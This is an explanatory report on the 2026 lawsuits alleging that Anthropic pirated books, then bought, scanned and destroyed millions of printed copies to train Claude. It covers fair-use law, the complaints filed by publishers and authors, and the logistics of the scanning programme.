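# The publishers' allegation that Anthropic bought, scanned and destroyed millions of books to train Claude

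## The lawsuits against Anthropic and the copyright law behind them

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is Claude, an AI service that answers questions and writes text. Former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, founded the company in January 2021, and it released Claude to the public in March 2023. To train Claude, Anthropic collected millions of books. It first downloaded pirated files, and from 2024 it bought printed copies, which contractors cut apart, scanned and discarded. Authors, book publishers and music publishers have sued Anthropic.

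In May 2026 publishers alleged in US federal court that Anthropic had bought books in bulk, paid for industrial scanning and left a recycling company to collect the remains. Judge William Alsup had already described the scanning and destruction in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), his ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He also held that scanning the purchased books was lawful.

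### Why developers train on books

Claude runs on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. In training, software splits the text into short fragments, converts them to numbers and adjusts the model over many passes until it captures how fragments tend to follow one another. The parties in *Bartz* agreed that Anthropic needed billions of words for any one model. Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* that a model trained only on books would have taken millions of them, and that a model trained on a mixture with a small share of books would still have taken hundreds of thousands.

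Quality matters as well as volume. Cognella, a Californian academic publisher, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that published writing is long, structured and polished, so it gives a model examples of complex syntax and sustained narrative that much internet text lacks. Cognella has an interest in valuing books highly, but evidence from Anthropic's side supports its point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told the *Bartz* court in a declaration that obtaining vast numbers of diverse books was important for a model with "truly generative capabilities". Alsup also quoted an exhibit on the value of "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of".

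Books were the cheap way to get that quality, though perhaps not the only way. Alsup accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Some companies have paid for such text. According to Cognella, Microsoft paid Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, an initial $10 million to use its content.

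### Pirated files and purchased books

Anthropic's books came from two sources, and the lawsuits make little sense unless one keeps them apart.

Anthropic began with pirated files. In January or February 2021 Ben Mann, another co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). LibGen and PiLiMi are shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without the copyright owners' permission. Alsup set out this history in the *Order on Fair Use*. He wrote that Mann knew the first two collections were pirated and that Anthropic knew the third was too. According to evidence he quoted, the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files.

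These figures count copies, and the number of distinct titles is smaller. Anthropic held five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. The list of works in the *Bartz* settlement has 482,460 entries, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The list omits many books, because a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration to be included.

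Cognella alleges that Anthropic downloaded books by torrenting, a form of file sharing in which software fetches small pieces of a file from many other people's computers and reassembles them. Such software often uploads pieces to other users by default, so several of the newer complaints accuse Anthropic of distributing books as well as copying them.

In 2024, Anthropic began buying printed books, often second-hand. It spent many millions of dollars on millions of copies and added the scans to what Alsup called its central library, a permanent digital collection that also held the pirated files. Engineers chose training texts from both. Anthropic had pirated some of the books it bought, and Alsup wrote that buying a book later would not cancel liability for having pirated it, though it might affect the damages. The same book can therefore be at issue in two disputes, one over a file pirated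 in 2021 and another over a paper copy bought in 2024. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi, so books it only bought and scanned do not qualify.

### Owning a copy and owning the copyright

Under US law, owning a book is separate from owning its copyright. Section 106(1) of the Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make copies of the work, known as the reproduction right. Other parts of section 106 give the owner control over adaptations and the distribution of copies to the public.

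The first-sale doctrine, in section 109(a), lets the owner of a lawfully made copy of a book resell, lend or destroy it without permission. The doctrine applies only to that physical copy and does not allow the owner to make another.

Cutting the spine off a second-hand novel and pulping the pages therefore involves none of the copyright owner's rights. Scanning the pages does, because it produces a copy. The destruction is the part of the story most likely to shock people, and Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, reported a public backlash in August 2026 against Anthropic's plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The destruction raises little difficulty under copyright law, but Anthropic needed a legal justification for the scanning and for every further copy it made in training.

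### Fair use

That justification is fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Act that permits some copying without a licence. The statute gives courts four factors to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
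3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, compared with the whole work. Judges also ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

No factor has a fixed threshold. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could record entire television programmes at home to watch later. A year later it ruled against a magazine that had printed fewer than 400 words from Gerald Ford's 200,000-word memoir, partly because those words were the heart of the book. Judges weigh the four factors together in light of the purposes of copyright, which leaves a lot to their judgment and makes outcomes hard to predict.

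Courts also weigh each use of a work separately. Alsup relied on an older case about the oil company Texaco, whose employees used scientific articles in three ways. The company had paid for the articles in its central library. Employees' copies for their own desk collections infringed. Copies for use in the laboratory were plausibly fair, but rare. Taking the same approach, Alsup approved Anthropic's training and its scanning of purchased books, each on different grounds, but refused to excuse the pirated library copies.

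### What a copyright owner can win

A copyright owner who wins may ask for statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work that requires no proof of actual loss. The notice to *Bartz* class members gave the range as $200 to $150,000 per work. The usual minimum is $750, and the maximum applies to wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works on the settlement list, damages would total about $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at $150,000 each. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 per work before costs and fees.

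Some plaintiffs also sue over the removal of copyright management information, which means details attached to a work, such as the author's name and the copyright notice. Knowingly removing these details can be unlawful in itself. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, which sued in August 2026, want up to $25,000 for each removal, Hong reported.

### Allegations, undisputed facts and verdicts

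A plaintiff files a complaint to open a lawsuit and may later amend it. Its contents are allegations until the defendant admits them or the plaintiff proves them. Some rest on inference. Cognella, for instance, found its titles in public catalogue data for the shadow libraries and reasoned that Anthropic must have downloaded them along with everything else. Other allegations repeat what a court has already written. Cognella's passage on the scanning cites Alsup's ruling and papers from the *Bartz* case, so it adds very little new evidence.

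Summary judgment is a ruling before trial on facts that the parties do not dispute. The judge must read anything unclear in favour of the side that did not ask for the ruling. Anthropic asked for it in *Bartz*, so the authors got the benefit of the doubt, and some statements in the *Order on Fair Use* are therefore firmer than others. The facts of the scanning are about as firm as they can be without a trial, because Alsup wrote that "All agree on the facts of the format change", his term for replacing each paper book with one digital copy. He assumed for the sake of argument that the finished models contain compressed copies of the authors' books, as the authors claimed, but he did not find that they do. He also accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies, which Anthropic could still have contested before a jury.

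Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies, but the parties settled, so *Bartz* never produced a jury verdict. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval*, where she wrote that success at trial "was not assured". A settlement lets both sides avoid the risk of trial and doesn't establish that either was right. Alsup's fair-use ruling came from a single trial judge, and other judges may choose whether to follow it.

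### The cases

*Bartz* was a class action, a suit in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Class members could leave the settlement and sue on their own, and those who did are called opt-out plaintiffs. The court counted only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, but opt-out plaintiffs brought several of the suits below.

Music publishers filed other lawsuits. They own the rights to lyrics and sheet music, which are separate from the rights to recordings, and an AI company can get this material from books. Sony and Warner Chappell allege that scanned books were among Anthropic's sources, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026).

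- **18 October 2023, *Concord I*.** Concord Music Group, Universal Music Publishing Group and ABKCO sued in the Middle District of Tennessee, the date and court given in AI Pay Per Crawl's *Every Active AI Copyright Lawsuit in 2026* (2026). The case later moved to the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that covers San Francisco.
- **19 August 2024, *Bartz*.** The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in the Northern District of California, according to the docket in Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024).
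- **28 January 2026, *Concord II*.** Concord, Universal Music Corp., Capitol CMG and other music publishers sued in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). They also named Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as defendants.
- **4 May 2026, *Cognella*.** The academic publisher sued in the Northern District of California.
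- **13 May 2026, *Cruz*.** A group of 28 opt-out authors sued in the same court, according to Revera's *Cruz v. Anthropic*.
- **May 2026, *Gilbert*.** Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, another opt-out author, sued in the District of Massachusetts. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* gives the month.
- **28 August 2026, *Sony*.** Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic, Amodei and Mann in the Northern District of California. Novaknown gives the date.

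Several more suits came between these dates. Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic and other AI companies in December 2025, and about 100 authors, estates and publishers brought *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* on 17 June 2026, according to Writer Beware. The publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* series sued in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). BMG and Round Hill Music also sued during 2026, bringing the number of music suits against Anthropic to five by Hong's count. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 cases across the whole industry as of 29 August 2026.

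## What the publishers alleged in May 2026

Several plaintiffs accused Anthropic in May 2026 of buying and scanning millions of books without permission. One version of the allegation adds that a recycling company collected what was left of the books, but that detail has no confirmed source among the May complaints. The academic publisher Cognella, which sued on 4 May, alleges the buying and scanning but does not mention destruction or recycling. An amended complaint by the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO is a likelier source, although press reports on it discuss song lyrics, not scanned books.

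### The recycling company

Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic in two cases and amended both complaints in 2026. *Concord I* concerns 499 songs, and *Concord II* concerns pirated books and the training of newer Claude models.

By 21 May the three publishers had filed a second amended complaint, according to MLex's *Music publishers file amended US claims against Anthropic* (2026). The complaint is part of *Concord I*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint*, and it omits the claims of contributory and vicarious infringement, which the publishers had dropped. Those claims sought to hold Anthropic responsible for copying by other people.

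Drecksler (2026), in *Music publishers amend their lyrics suit against Anthropic*, gives a different date, reporting that the publishers filed a 71-page second amended complaint on 22 July. The complaint draws on records Anthropic handed over in the lawsuit, which the publishers say show Anthropic's staff and contract workers asking Claude for lyrics during training.

It is unclear from the reports whether these are two filings or one. Another amendment would normally produce a third amended complaint, so Drecksler may be describing a fuller public version of the May document. Parties often black out confidential passages at first and release them later, which would fit the emphasis on internal records. A wrong date in one of the reports would explain the conflict just as well. None of the three accounts mentions scanned books or a recycling company.

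*Concord II* is the other candidate. On 6 April the same publishers submitted a proposed amendment, Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). In a passage on scanning, they allege that Anthropic bought physical books, turned them into digital files and added the files to its central library. The passage doesn't mention destruction or a recycler. The amended complaint had taken effect by late August, because Sony and Warner Chappell cite Ben Mann's formal answer to it in their own suit. It may have reached the docket in May, possibly with different wording.

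Anthropic had up to two million books cut up and recycled in 2024 and 2025, according to Clubic's *Scandale IA* (2026), a French press report based on court documents unsealed in late January 2026. Any plaintiff writing in May could therefore have taken the detail about recycling from the public record. It is unclear who made the allegation and when, but that gives little reason to question whether the recycling happened.

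Law360's *3 Suits Say Meta, Anthropic Pirating Books In AI 'Arms Race'* (2026) reported that Elsevier, other book publishers and the novelist Scott Turow filed a separate suit in New York the same week, on 5 May, against Meta rather than Anthropic.

### Cognella's complaint and its near-copies

Cognella publishes textbooks, course readers and other teaching materials, and it owns or exclusively licenses thousands of copyrights. It sued Meta and Anthropic separately on the same day. The Anthropic case went to Judge Rita Lin, according to Law360.

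Cognella mentions the scanning twice in its complaint. In the introduction, it alleges that Anthropic "purchased and scanned millions of physical books" without authorisation. Later, it says that Anthropic has bought books since 2024, often in batches of tens of thousands, and has spent millions of dollars buying and scanning them. It also objects that Anthropic turned the books into training material without payment. Cognella presumably means that Anthropic paid no licence fee, since it says in the same paragraph that Anthropic paid for the books.

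All the factual detail comes from *Bartz*. Cognella cites a July 2025 ruling by Judge Alsup, issued a month after his *Order on Fair Use*, for the start date and the batches, and another document on the *Bartz* docket for the spending. Cognella itself adds only that it never gave permission. The newer material in its complaint covers other subjects, such as licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, and research on how much of a book Claude can reproduce.

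Cognella makes three legal claims:

- **Direct infringement.** Anthropic copied and distributed Cognella's works itself.
- **Contributory infringement.** By uploading pieces of pirated files while torrenting, Anthropic helped other people to infringe.
- **Removal of copyright management information.** Anthropic stripped this information out while processing the files.

Scanning has almost no role in any of the claims. Under direct infringement, Cognella lists downloading, distribution by torrent, copying while preparing the text and copying during training, and it refers throughout to "pirated copies" of its works. The claim also incorporates the earlier paragraphs, which mention scanning, but Cognella never alleges that Anthropic bought and scanned a Cognella book. It cites the shadow libraries' catalogues as evidence that Anthropic pirated its titles, and offers no similar evidence for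 paper copies. A copyright owner can sue only over copies of its own works, so the scanning passage is closer to background than to a separate claim.

The omission of the destruction makes legal sense too, since destroying a purchased book infringes no copyright.

Two more lawsuits used the same passage that month. Chicken Soup for the Soul sued Anthropic alone on 7 May. Bloomberg Law reported that its March suit had also named OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. The novelist R. O. Kwon and 33 other plaintiffs, all authors or authors' companies rather than publishers, sued on 15 May.

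The same two law firms, Stris & Maher and Freedman Normand Friedland, drafted all three complaints. The introductory passages on scanning are identical, except that Cognella's complaint has the misprint "It's downloading", which the later two correct to "Its". The complaints therefore repeat a single account and do not corroborate one another.

These plaintiffs' evidence that Anthropic took their works differs only for the pirated copies. Chicken Soup for the Soul says its series has hundreds of titles and has sold more than 500 million copies. Like Cognella, it infers from public catalogue data that Anthropic must have downloaded its books. Kwon and her co-plaintiffs can cite the list of works in the *Bartz* settlement, which is better evidence because it covers books in the versions of LibGen and PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded. The list can't show that Anthropic also bought paper copies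 of any of those books.

PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026) describes another, even narrower suit, which Daniel Gilbert filed without a lawyer in Massachusetts on 26 May. It concerns the LibGen copy of *Hacking World of Warcraft*, a 2007 book he co-wrote.

### Why music publishers care about scanned books

Music publishers earn money by licensing song lyrics and music to companies such as Hal Leonard and Alfred Music, which pay to print them in songbooks and sheet music. Scanning a second-hand Elton John songbook copies every lyric and score in it. An anthology can hold songs from many catalogues, so scanning one may copy songs owned by several publishers.

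Most of the publishers' allegations about training concern text from the web, including licensed lyric sites such as MusixMatch and LyricFind. Anthropic has argued that lyrics are "freely" available online, according to Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). The publishers reply that lyric sites pay for the right to display them. Anthropic's argument does not apply to printed songbooks, because they were sold, and most carry a warning against unauthorised copying.

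In *Concord II*, Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs list 714 songs that they say appeared in books Anthropic torrented, and 20,517 that they say Anthropic used in training or Claude reproduced in its output. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for the second set alone would be about $3.08 billion, consistent with the over $3 billion that Fortune (2026) reported the publishers were seeking. The publishers also accuse Anthropic of profiting from its users' infringement and of removing copyright information, though the April amendment dropped a claim of contributory infringement.

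The publishers allege that the scanned books include "hundreds or more" songbooks and sheet-music collections, but they have no list of songs from those books. They cite an unsealed Anthropic memo in which "music" appears as a category of book. That category could include songbooks, but it could equally include biographies of composers or histories of jazz. The publishers have much better evidence for the pirated books, because the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues give titles, among them *The Best Songs Ever* and *Harry Styles Songbook*. An inventory of the books Anthropic bought would supply the missing titles. The publishers expect to learn the full extent of the copying through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

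The claim about removing copyright information is also hard to extend to scanned books. The publishers' main evidence is a 2021 discussion in which Anthropic employees compared software called Newspaper, Readability and jusText. These tools extract the main text from a web page and can omit the copyright notice at the bottom. The discussion is therefore some evidence about how Anthropic handled lyrics from websites, but much weaker evidence about how it handled the copyright pages of printed songbooks.

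The music publishers also argue that Anthropic's scanning differs from Google Books, the project they say Anthropic modelled it on. Google scanned books for a public search tool, and US courts held that project to be fair use. The publishers argue that Anthropic gives readers no such tool and keeps the text for its own purposes.

### The Sony and Warner Chappell complaint

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell repeated the allegation in stronger terms on 28 August. Oppenheim + Zebrak, the law firm behind both *Concord* cases, also represents them. The publishers' passage on scanning closely follows the one from April, with the same comparison to Google Books and the same claim that the scanned books included hundreds of songbooks.

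Sony Music Publishing and its co-plaintiffs describe a "destructive scanning" operation in which Anthropic buys millions of second-hand books, scans them and destroys the remains. The destruction is the main new allegation. They do not mention a recycling company in that description. They write in the present tense, as though the operation continues, but the only internal document they cite for it is a plan from 2024.

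The publishers use that plan to make a point about motive. According to the complaint, Anthropic's employees recognised that destroying books symbolised what many people think AI is doing to the arts. In support, the publishers quote the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The quotation shows a wish for secrecy but not the reason for it, since a company might hide such a project from competitors, booksellers or copyright owners.

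The publishers' wider case is based on torrenting, training and output, and the removal of copyright information. They say Dario Amodei and Mann are personally responsible only for the torrenting. One exhibit lists songs from pirated books, and another lists tens of thousands of songs that they say Anthropic used in training. As in *Concord II*, the passage on scanning does not name any songbook that Anthropic bought.

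| Plaintiffs | Date | Works at issue | Allegation about paper books | Source cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concord Music Group and others (*Concord II*) | Proposed 6 April 2026 | 714 songs in pirated books; 20,517 songs in training or output | Anthropic bought and scanned millions, including songbooks | *Order on Fair Use*; unsealed Anthropic memo |
| Cognella | 4 May 2026 | Textbooks and teaching materials | Anthropic bought and scanned millions | Alsup's July 2025 ruling; another *Bartz* document |
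| Chicken Soup for the Soul | 7 May 2026 | Books in the series | Same introductory passage as Cognella | None in that passage |
| Kwon and others | 15 May 2026 | Books on the *Bartz* settlement list | Same introductory passage as Cognella | None in that passage |
| Sony Music Publishing and others | 28 August 2026 | Songs in pirated books; tens of thousands of songs in training or output | Anthropic bought, scanned and destroyed millions, including songbooks | *Order on Fair Use*; unsealed 2024 planning document |

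### "Destroyed", "millions" and "to train"

People usually summarize the allegation by saying that Anthropic destroyed millions of books to train Claude. Each part of that summary has some support, but some parts have more than others.

"Destroyed" is accurate for the paper copies, as both sides in *Bartz* agreed. Saying that the paper was recycled doesn't contradict this, because recycling is one way to dispose of a destroyed book. Anthropic kept the scans, so the word would mislead if it suggested that the text was lost. The passages on scanning in these complaints also don't allege that Anthropic destroyed the last surviving copy of any book. Sony and Warner Chappell describe the books simply as second-hand.

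The word **"millions"** is supported by Judge Alsup, who wrote that Anthropic bought millions of print copies. The exact number is less certain, because none of the passages on scanning gives a total and Clubic's figure of up to two million is a ceiling. If the true number were well below two million, "millions" would be an exaggeration. As with the pirated files, the figure counts copies, so the number of titles may be smaller.

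**"To train"** is the weakest part of the allegation. Training was a major purpose of the scanning, but that does not mean Claude trained on every scanned book. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs say that Anthropic does not use all the text in the library for training. This concession suits them because they want to treat the library copies as infringements regardless of what Anthropic later did with them.

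Sony and Warner Chappell are less consistent. Early in their complaint, they allege that Anthropic trained Claude on the copies it had gathered, including those from scanned books. In the detailed passage on scanning, they say only that Anthropic added the text to its library "for potential later use in AI training". The second claim is closer to the evidence they cite.

The purchased books may still have mattered more in training Claude than the pirated ones from LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic denies that it trained its commercial models on those two collections. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) reports that the company, in its answer to Gilbert, says it halted the run to remove the books. Sony and Warner Chappell reply that Anthropic relies on a narrow definition of training. They allege that at least one commercial Claude model learned from text written by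 another model, and that this other model had trained on material from the pirate libraries.

### Anthropic's response

Law360 reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment when Cognella sued. After Sony and Warner Chappell later filed a music suit, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that their complaint was the third from the same law firm, that it was "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts", and that the company would defend itself "robustly".

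The spokesperson was right about the lawyers, as Fortune confirmed, and the passage on scanning does draw heavily on *Concord II* and *Bartz*. These are fair objections to treating the August complaint as a new discovery, but they are weaker as an answer to its claims. Sony and Warner Chappell own different songs from the *Concord* plaintiffs, so they need their own suit to recover anything for those songs. An allegation that repeats facts from a court ruling is also easier to believe than one supported only by a plaintiff's word.

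Anthropic's most detailed reply is its answer to Gilbert, dated 19 August. In it, Anthropic admits the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads and that the versions it downloaded included at least part of Gilbert's book. PayAuthors reported that Anthropic also asks the court to declare that its copying of the book was fair use. That answer concerns a pirated file, but Anthropic can hardly deny the facts about the purchased books because it accepted them in *Bartz*. Its dispute with the publishers is therefore mainly about whether the scanning was lawful.

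## How the books were bought, cut, scanned and recycled

Anthropic already had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* when it bought a print copy. Contractors cut it apart, scanned the pages and threw them away. The seller and price are not public, but court records describe how Anthropic bought and processed this copy and millions of other books.

Anthropic called the programme Project Panama internally. Judge Alsup described its main steps in the *Order on Fair Use*. The names of the sellers, the details of the machinery and the role of a recycling company come from exhibits that the court unsealed in January 2026, which The Washington Post reported on 27 January. Many other outlets repeated the Post's quotations, so a detail that appears in several articles may have only one source. Some of the later coverage gets the dates wrong. Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) puts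 the unsealing in late July, but Hershberger (2026), in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book*, quoted the documents on 28 January.

### Why Anthropic bought books instead of licensing them

According to Alsup, Anthropic pirated books at first because its leaders wanted to avoid long negotiations, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became worried about using pirated files, and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He was asked to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little of the slog as possible.

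In spring 2024, Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers to ask about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup wrote that Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. Publishers Weekly suggested that the judge may have been referring to deals by HarperCollins and Wiley. Nobody can know how Anthropic's talks would have ended, and the rules of summary judgment required Alsup to draw inferences in the authors' favour.

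A few licences would not have met Turvey's brief, because a publisher can license only the books whose rights it controls. According to Hershberger, Anthropic estimated that the world has about 130 million distinct books. Second-hand booksellers stock books from a huge number of publishers and can sell them without anyone's permission.

Cost was probably another reason to buy printed books. Alsup assumed that authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for printed ones. Authors and publishers get nothing from the sale of a second-hand copy.

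Buying may not have been cheaper overall. Microsoft initially paid Informa $10 million, so the tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic reportedly spent on Project Panama could have covered several deals of that size. Licensed books might also have arrived as digital files that needed no scanning. But a few such deals would have left out most of the world's publishers, and each new deal would have required another negotiation.

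Gülen (2025) interprets the hiring of Turvey as an attempt to repeat Google's approach, which had survived in court. That fits the timing better than the explanation in Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know that they were destroying millions of*, which describes Project Panama as exploiting a loophole that Alsup's ruling created. Anthropic began buying books in 2024 and Alsup ruled in June 2025, so the company started cutting up books before any court had approved what it was doing.

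### The sellers, the orders and the cost

Alsup wrote that Turvey and his team emailed major book distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk for a "research library". The phrase was accurate, since Anthropic built a permanent collection for research, but a bookseller could easily have thought it meant a library where people would read the printed books.

Alsup did not name the sellers, but Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* names two large second-hand booksellers, Better World Books and World of Books. If the batches that Cognella described held 50,000 books each, two million books would take 40 orders.

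Anthropic also considered buying from libraries, including "chronically underfunded" ones, and from shops such as the Strand in New York, according to Tech Brew (2026). Literary Hub says that Anthropic did spend money at libraries and at shops like the Strand. Tech Brew's version is safer, because a plan that lists a library as a possible source doesn't show that the library sold anything.

Some of the books may have come from Europe. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had acquired "massive shipments" of second-hand books there. Alsup did not say in his order in which countries Anthropic bought its books.

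The orders brought in a wide range of popular books. Anthropic bought and scanned all nine titles at issue in *Bartz*, whereas its pirated files included only six of them. A random selection of even two million titles, about 1.5 per cent of the 130 million that Anthropic thought existed, would almost certainly have missed most of the nine. But bulk second-hand stock consists largely of books that sold well when they were new, and these are also the books whose authors are most likely to be in a position to sue.

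The spending figures are vague. Alsup's "many millions of dollars" covers only buying the books, while the tens of millions reported by Tech Brew and Slashdot seems to include cutting and scanning them. If Anthropic spent between $20 million and $90 million in total on two million books, each book cost $10 to $45 to buy, cut and scan. If there were 500,000 books, each cost $40 to $180. The upper part of that range looks too high for second-hand books bought by the thousand, which is weak evidence that Anthropic processed well over 500,000.

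According to the 2024 planning document that Sony and Warner Chappell quote, Anthropic aimed to scan every book in the world and wanted to keep the work quiet. Literary Hub, citing the Post, reports that the programme worried some people inside Anthropic, so concern about appearances was probably part of the reason for secrecy. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, because sellers can ask for more money if they know a rich company wants every book.

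### From bound book to searchable file

A bound book is awkward to scan because someone has to turn each page and hold it flat. Cutting off the spine, where the pages are glued or sewn together, leaves loose sheets. Fortune explains that a high-speed scanner can take in these sheets one after another.

The contractor planned to remove the spines with a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" that would "neatly cut" the books, according to filings quoted in Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted by How It Was Destroying*. Such a machine presses a blade through the whole thickness of the book. Alsup confirmed that workers stripped off the bindings and cut the pages to a workable size, though he did not mention hydraulics. Sheets are more likely to jam a feeder if their widths are uneven or traces of glue remain along one edge, so trimming them helps.

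The contractors then scanned the loose pages on what the filings call "high speed, high quality, production level scanners". *The Herd* would have gone through as a stack of sheets, in a single pass if the scanner read both sides at once. The contractors also scanned the front and back covers of paperbacks.

At this point the book is only a set of pictures, which cannot be searched or used as text to train a language model. Optical character recognition software converts the pictures to text by comparing the shapes on the page with known letters. Each printed book became one PDF file containing the page images and the machine-readable text. The software makes mistakes, especially with faded print or unusual typefaces, so keeping the images allows someone to check a doubtful passage or run better software later.

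The pirated collections from LibGen and PiLiMi had come with catalogues listing details such as title, author and ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition. The second-hand books came without a catalogue, so Anthropic made its own. Without this catalogue, an engineer could not have found *The Herd* among millions of files or noticed that the company already had pirated copies of it. The finished files went into the central library, and Anthropic later used some of them for training.

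Copies may also exist outside Anthropic. Alsup noted that the scanning contractors might have made further copies while producing the final files. Neither side raised the point, and he did not pursue it.

### The paper and the recycler

Alsup wrote only that the cut pages were thrown away. Landymore, citing the unsealed filings, reports that the contractor would schedule a recycling company to collect them once the scanning was done. Euronews adds that the paper went to recycling plants for pulping, which breaks paper down into wet fibre for new paper or card.

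The wording quoted from the filings describes what a contractor would do, so on its own it is only evidence of a plan. Combined with Alsup's finding, it is still convincing evidence that the books were recycled. Anthropic's contractors certainly disposed of the paper, and recycling is the ordinary way to do that in bulk. If an average book weighs half a kilogram, two million books weigh 1,000 tonnes, far too much for ordinary office waste collection. None of these accounts names the recycling company.

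### Who did the scanning

The contractor was probably Datamation Imaging Services, a document-scanning company in Illinois. The Korea Daily links Anthropic's book purchases to Datamation. In *Claude*, the Substack author p4sc4l (2026) presents a report that Claude itself wrote about the court exhibits. The report lists a proposal from Datamation, a record of payments to it, photographs of a warehouse and extracts from Turvey's deposition, his sworn pretrial testimony.

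A summary by Anthropic's own product is an odd source for Anthropic's conduct, and this one does not transcribe in full three of the most important exhibits, which are scanned images. It does give each exhibit's docket number, so anyone with access to the court file can check it. The photographs have some support from Huxiu's *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), a Chinese article told from the point of view of a second-hand novel on its way to the cutting machine. The article reproduces a warehouse picture from the court documents and credits it to the Post.

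According to p4sc4l, Datamation's usual clients are school districts, insurers, law firms and hospitals, and estimates of its staff range from about 20 to 50. Datamation may not have worked alone, because Alsup referred to Anthropic's "service providers" in the plural. He also wrote at one point that "Anthropic or its vendors" stripped the bindings, so Anthropic's own staff may have done some of the cutting.

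### Two million books in six months

The best-known figure for the scale of the scanning also describes planned work. Literary Hub quotes a proposal to "convert from 500,000 to two million books over a six-month period" and says it went out to vendors, whereas Slashdot attributes the figure to a vendor's own document. Other outlets have since presented the figure as more than a plan. Huxiu gives it as what the process can handle in six months. Clubic reports that Anthropic had up to two million books cut up and recycled, a number that may well come from the same proposal, since it matches the upper figure.

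The true total could be lower if a contractor fell short of its target, or higher if it continued for a year at the same rate or shared the work with others. Alsup's "millions", taken literally, means at least two million, and he wrote that Anthropic had every purchased copy scanned. But he gave no count of copies or distinct titles. The exact spending, the average price of a book and the number of contractors are also unknown.

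Even so, the proposal lets us estimate how large the operation had to be. Six months has 130 working days at five days a week, so scanning two million books in that time means scanning about 15,400 a day. At 300 pages a book, that is about 4.6 million pages, or 2.3 million double-sided sheets, a day. The scanners would have to take in about 4,800 sheets a minute during an eight-hour shift.

The number of machines needed depends on their speed, but the quoted filings give neither a speed nor a model. The table therefore uses an assumed speed of 100 sheets a minute for a scanner that reads both sides in one pass. For comparison, it includes a cradle station, where an operator photographs an intact book and turns a page every five seconds. Both speeds are round numbers chosen for the calculation.

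| | 500,000 books | Two million books |
|---|---|---|
| Books per working day | 3,850 | 15,400 |
| Pages per working day | 1.15 million | 4.6 million |
| Books to cut per minute | 8 | 32 |
| Sheets to feed per minute | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Scanners needed if they never stop | 12 | 48 |
| Scanners needed if they run half the time | 24 | 96 |
| Cradle stations needed if they never stop | 100 | 400 |

Scanners stop when operators load them, clear jams and check the images, so the figures for half-time running are more realistic. Either a second daily shift or scanners twice as fast would halve the number of machines needed.

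The lower target looks manageable for a medium-sized scanning company, but the upper one would need a small factory. Cutting could hold up the work as easily as scanning. If one person needs a minute to take off a book's cover, slice away the spine and trim the pages, the upper target would need 32 people cutting all day. A company with 50 employees would struggle to do that alongside its normal business. If Datamation was the only contractor and the staff estimates are right, it must have hired a lot of people or worked nearer the lower target.

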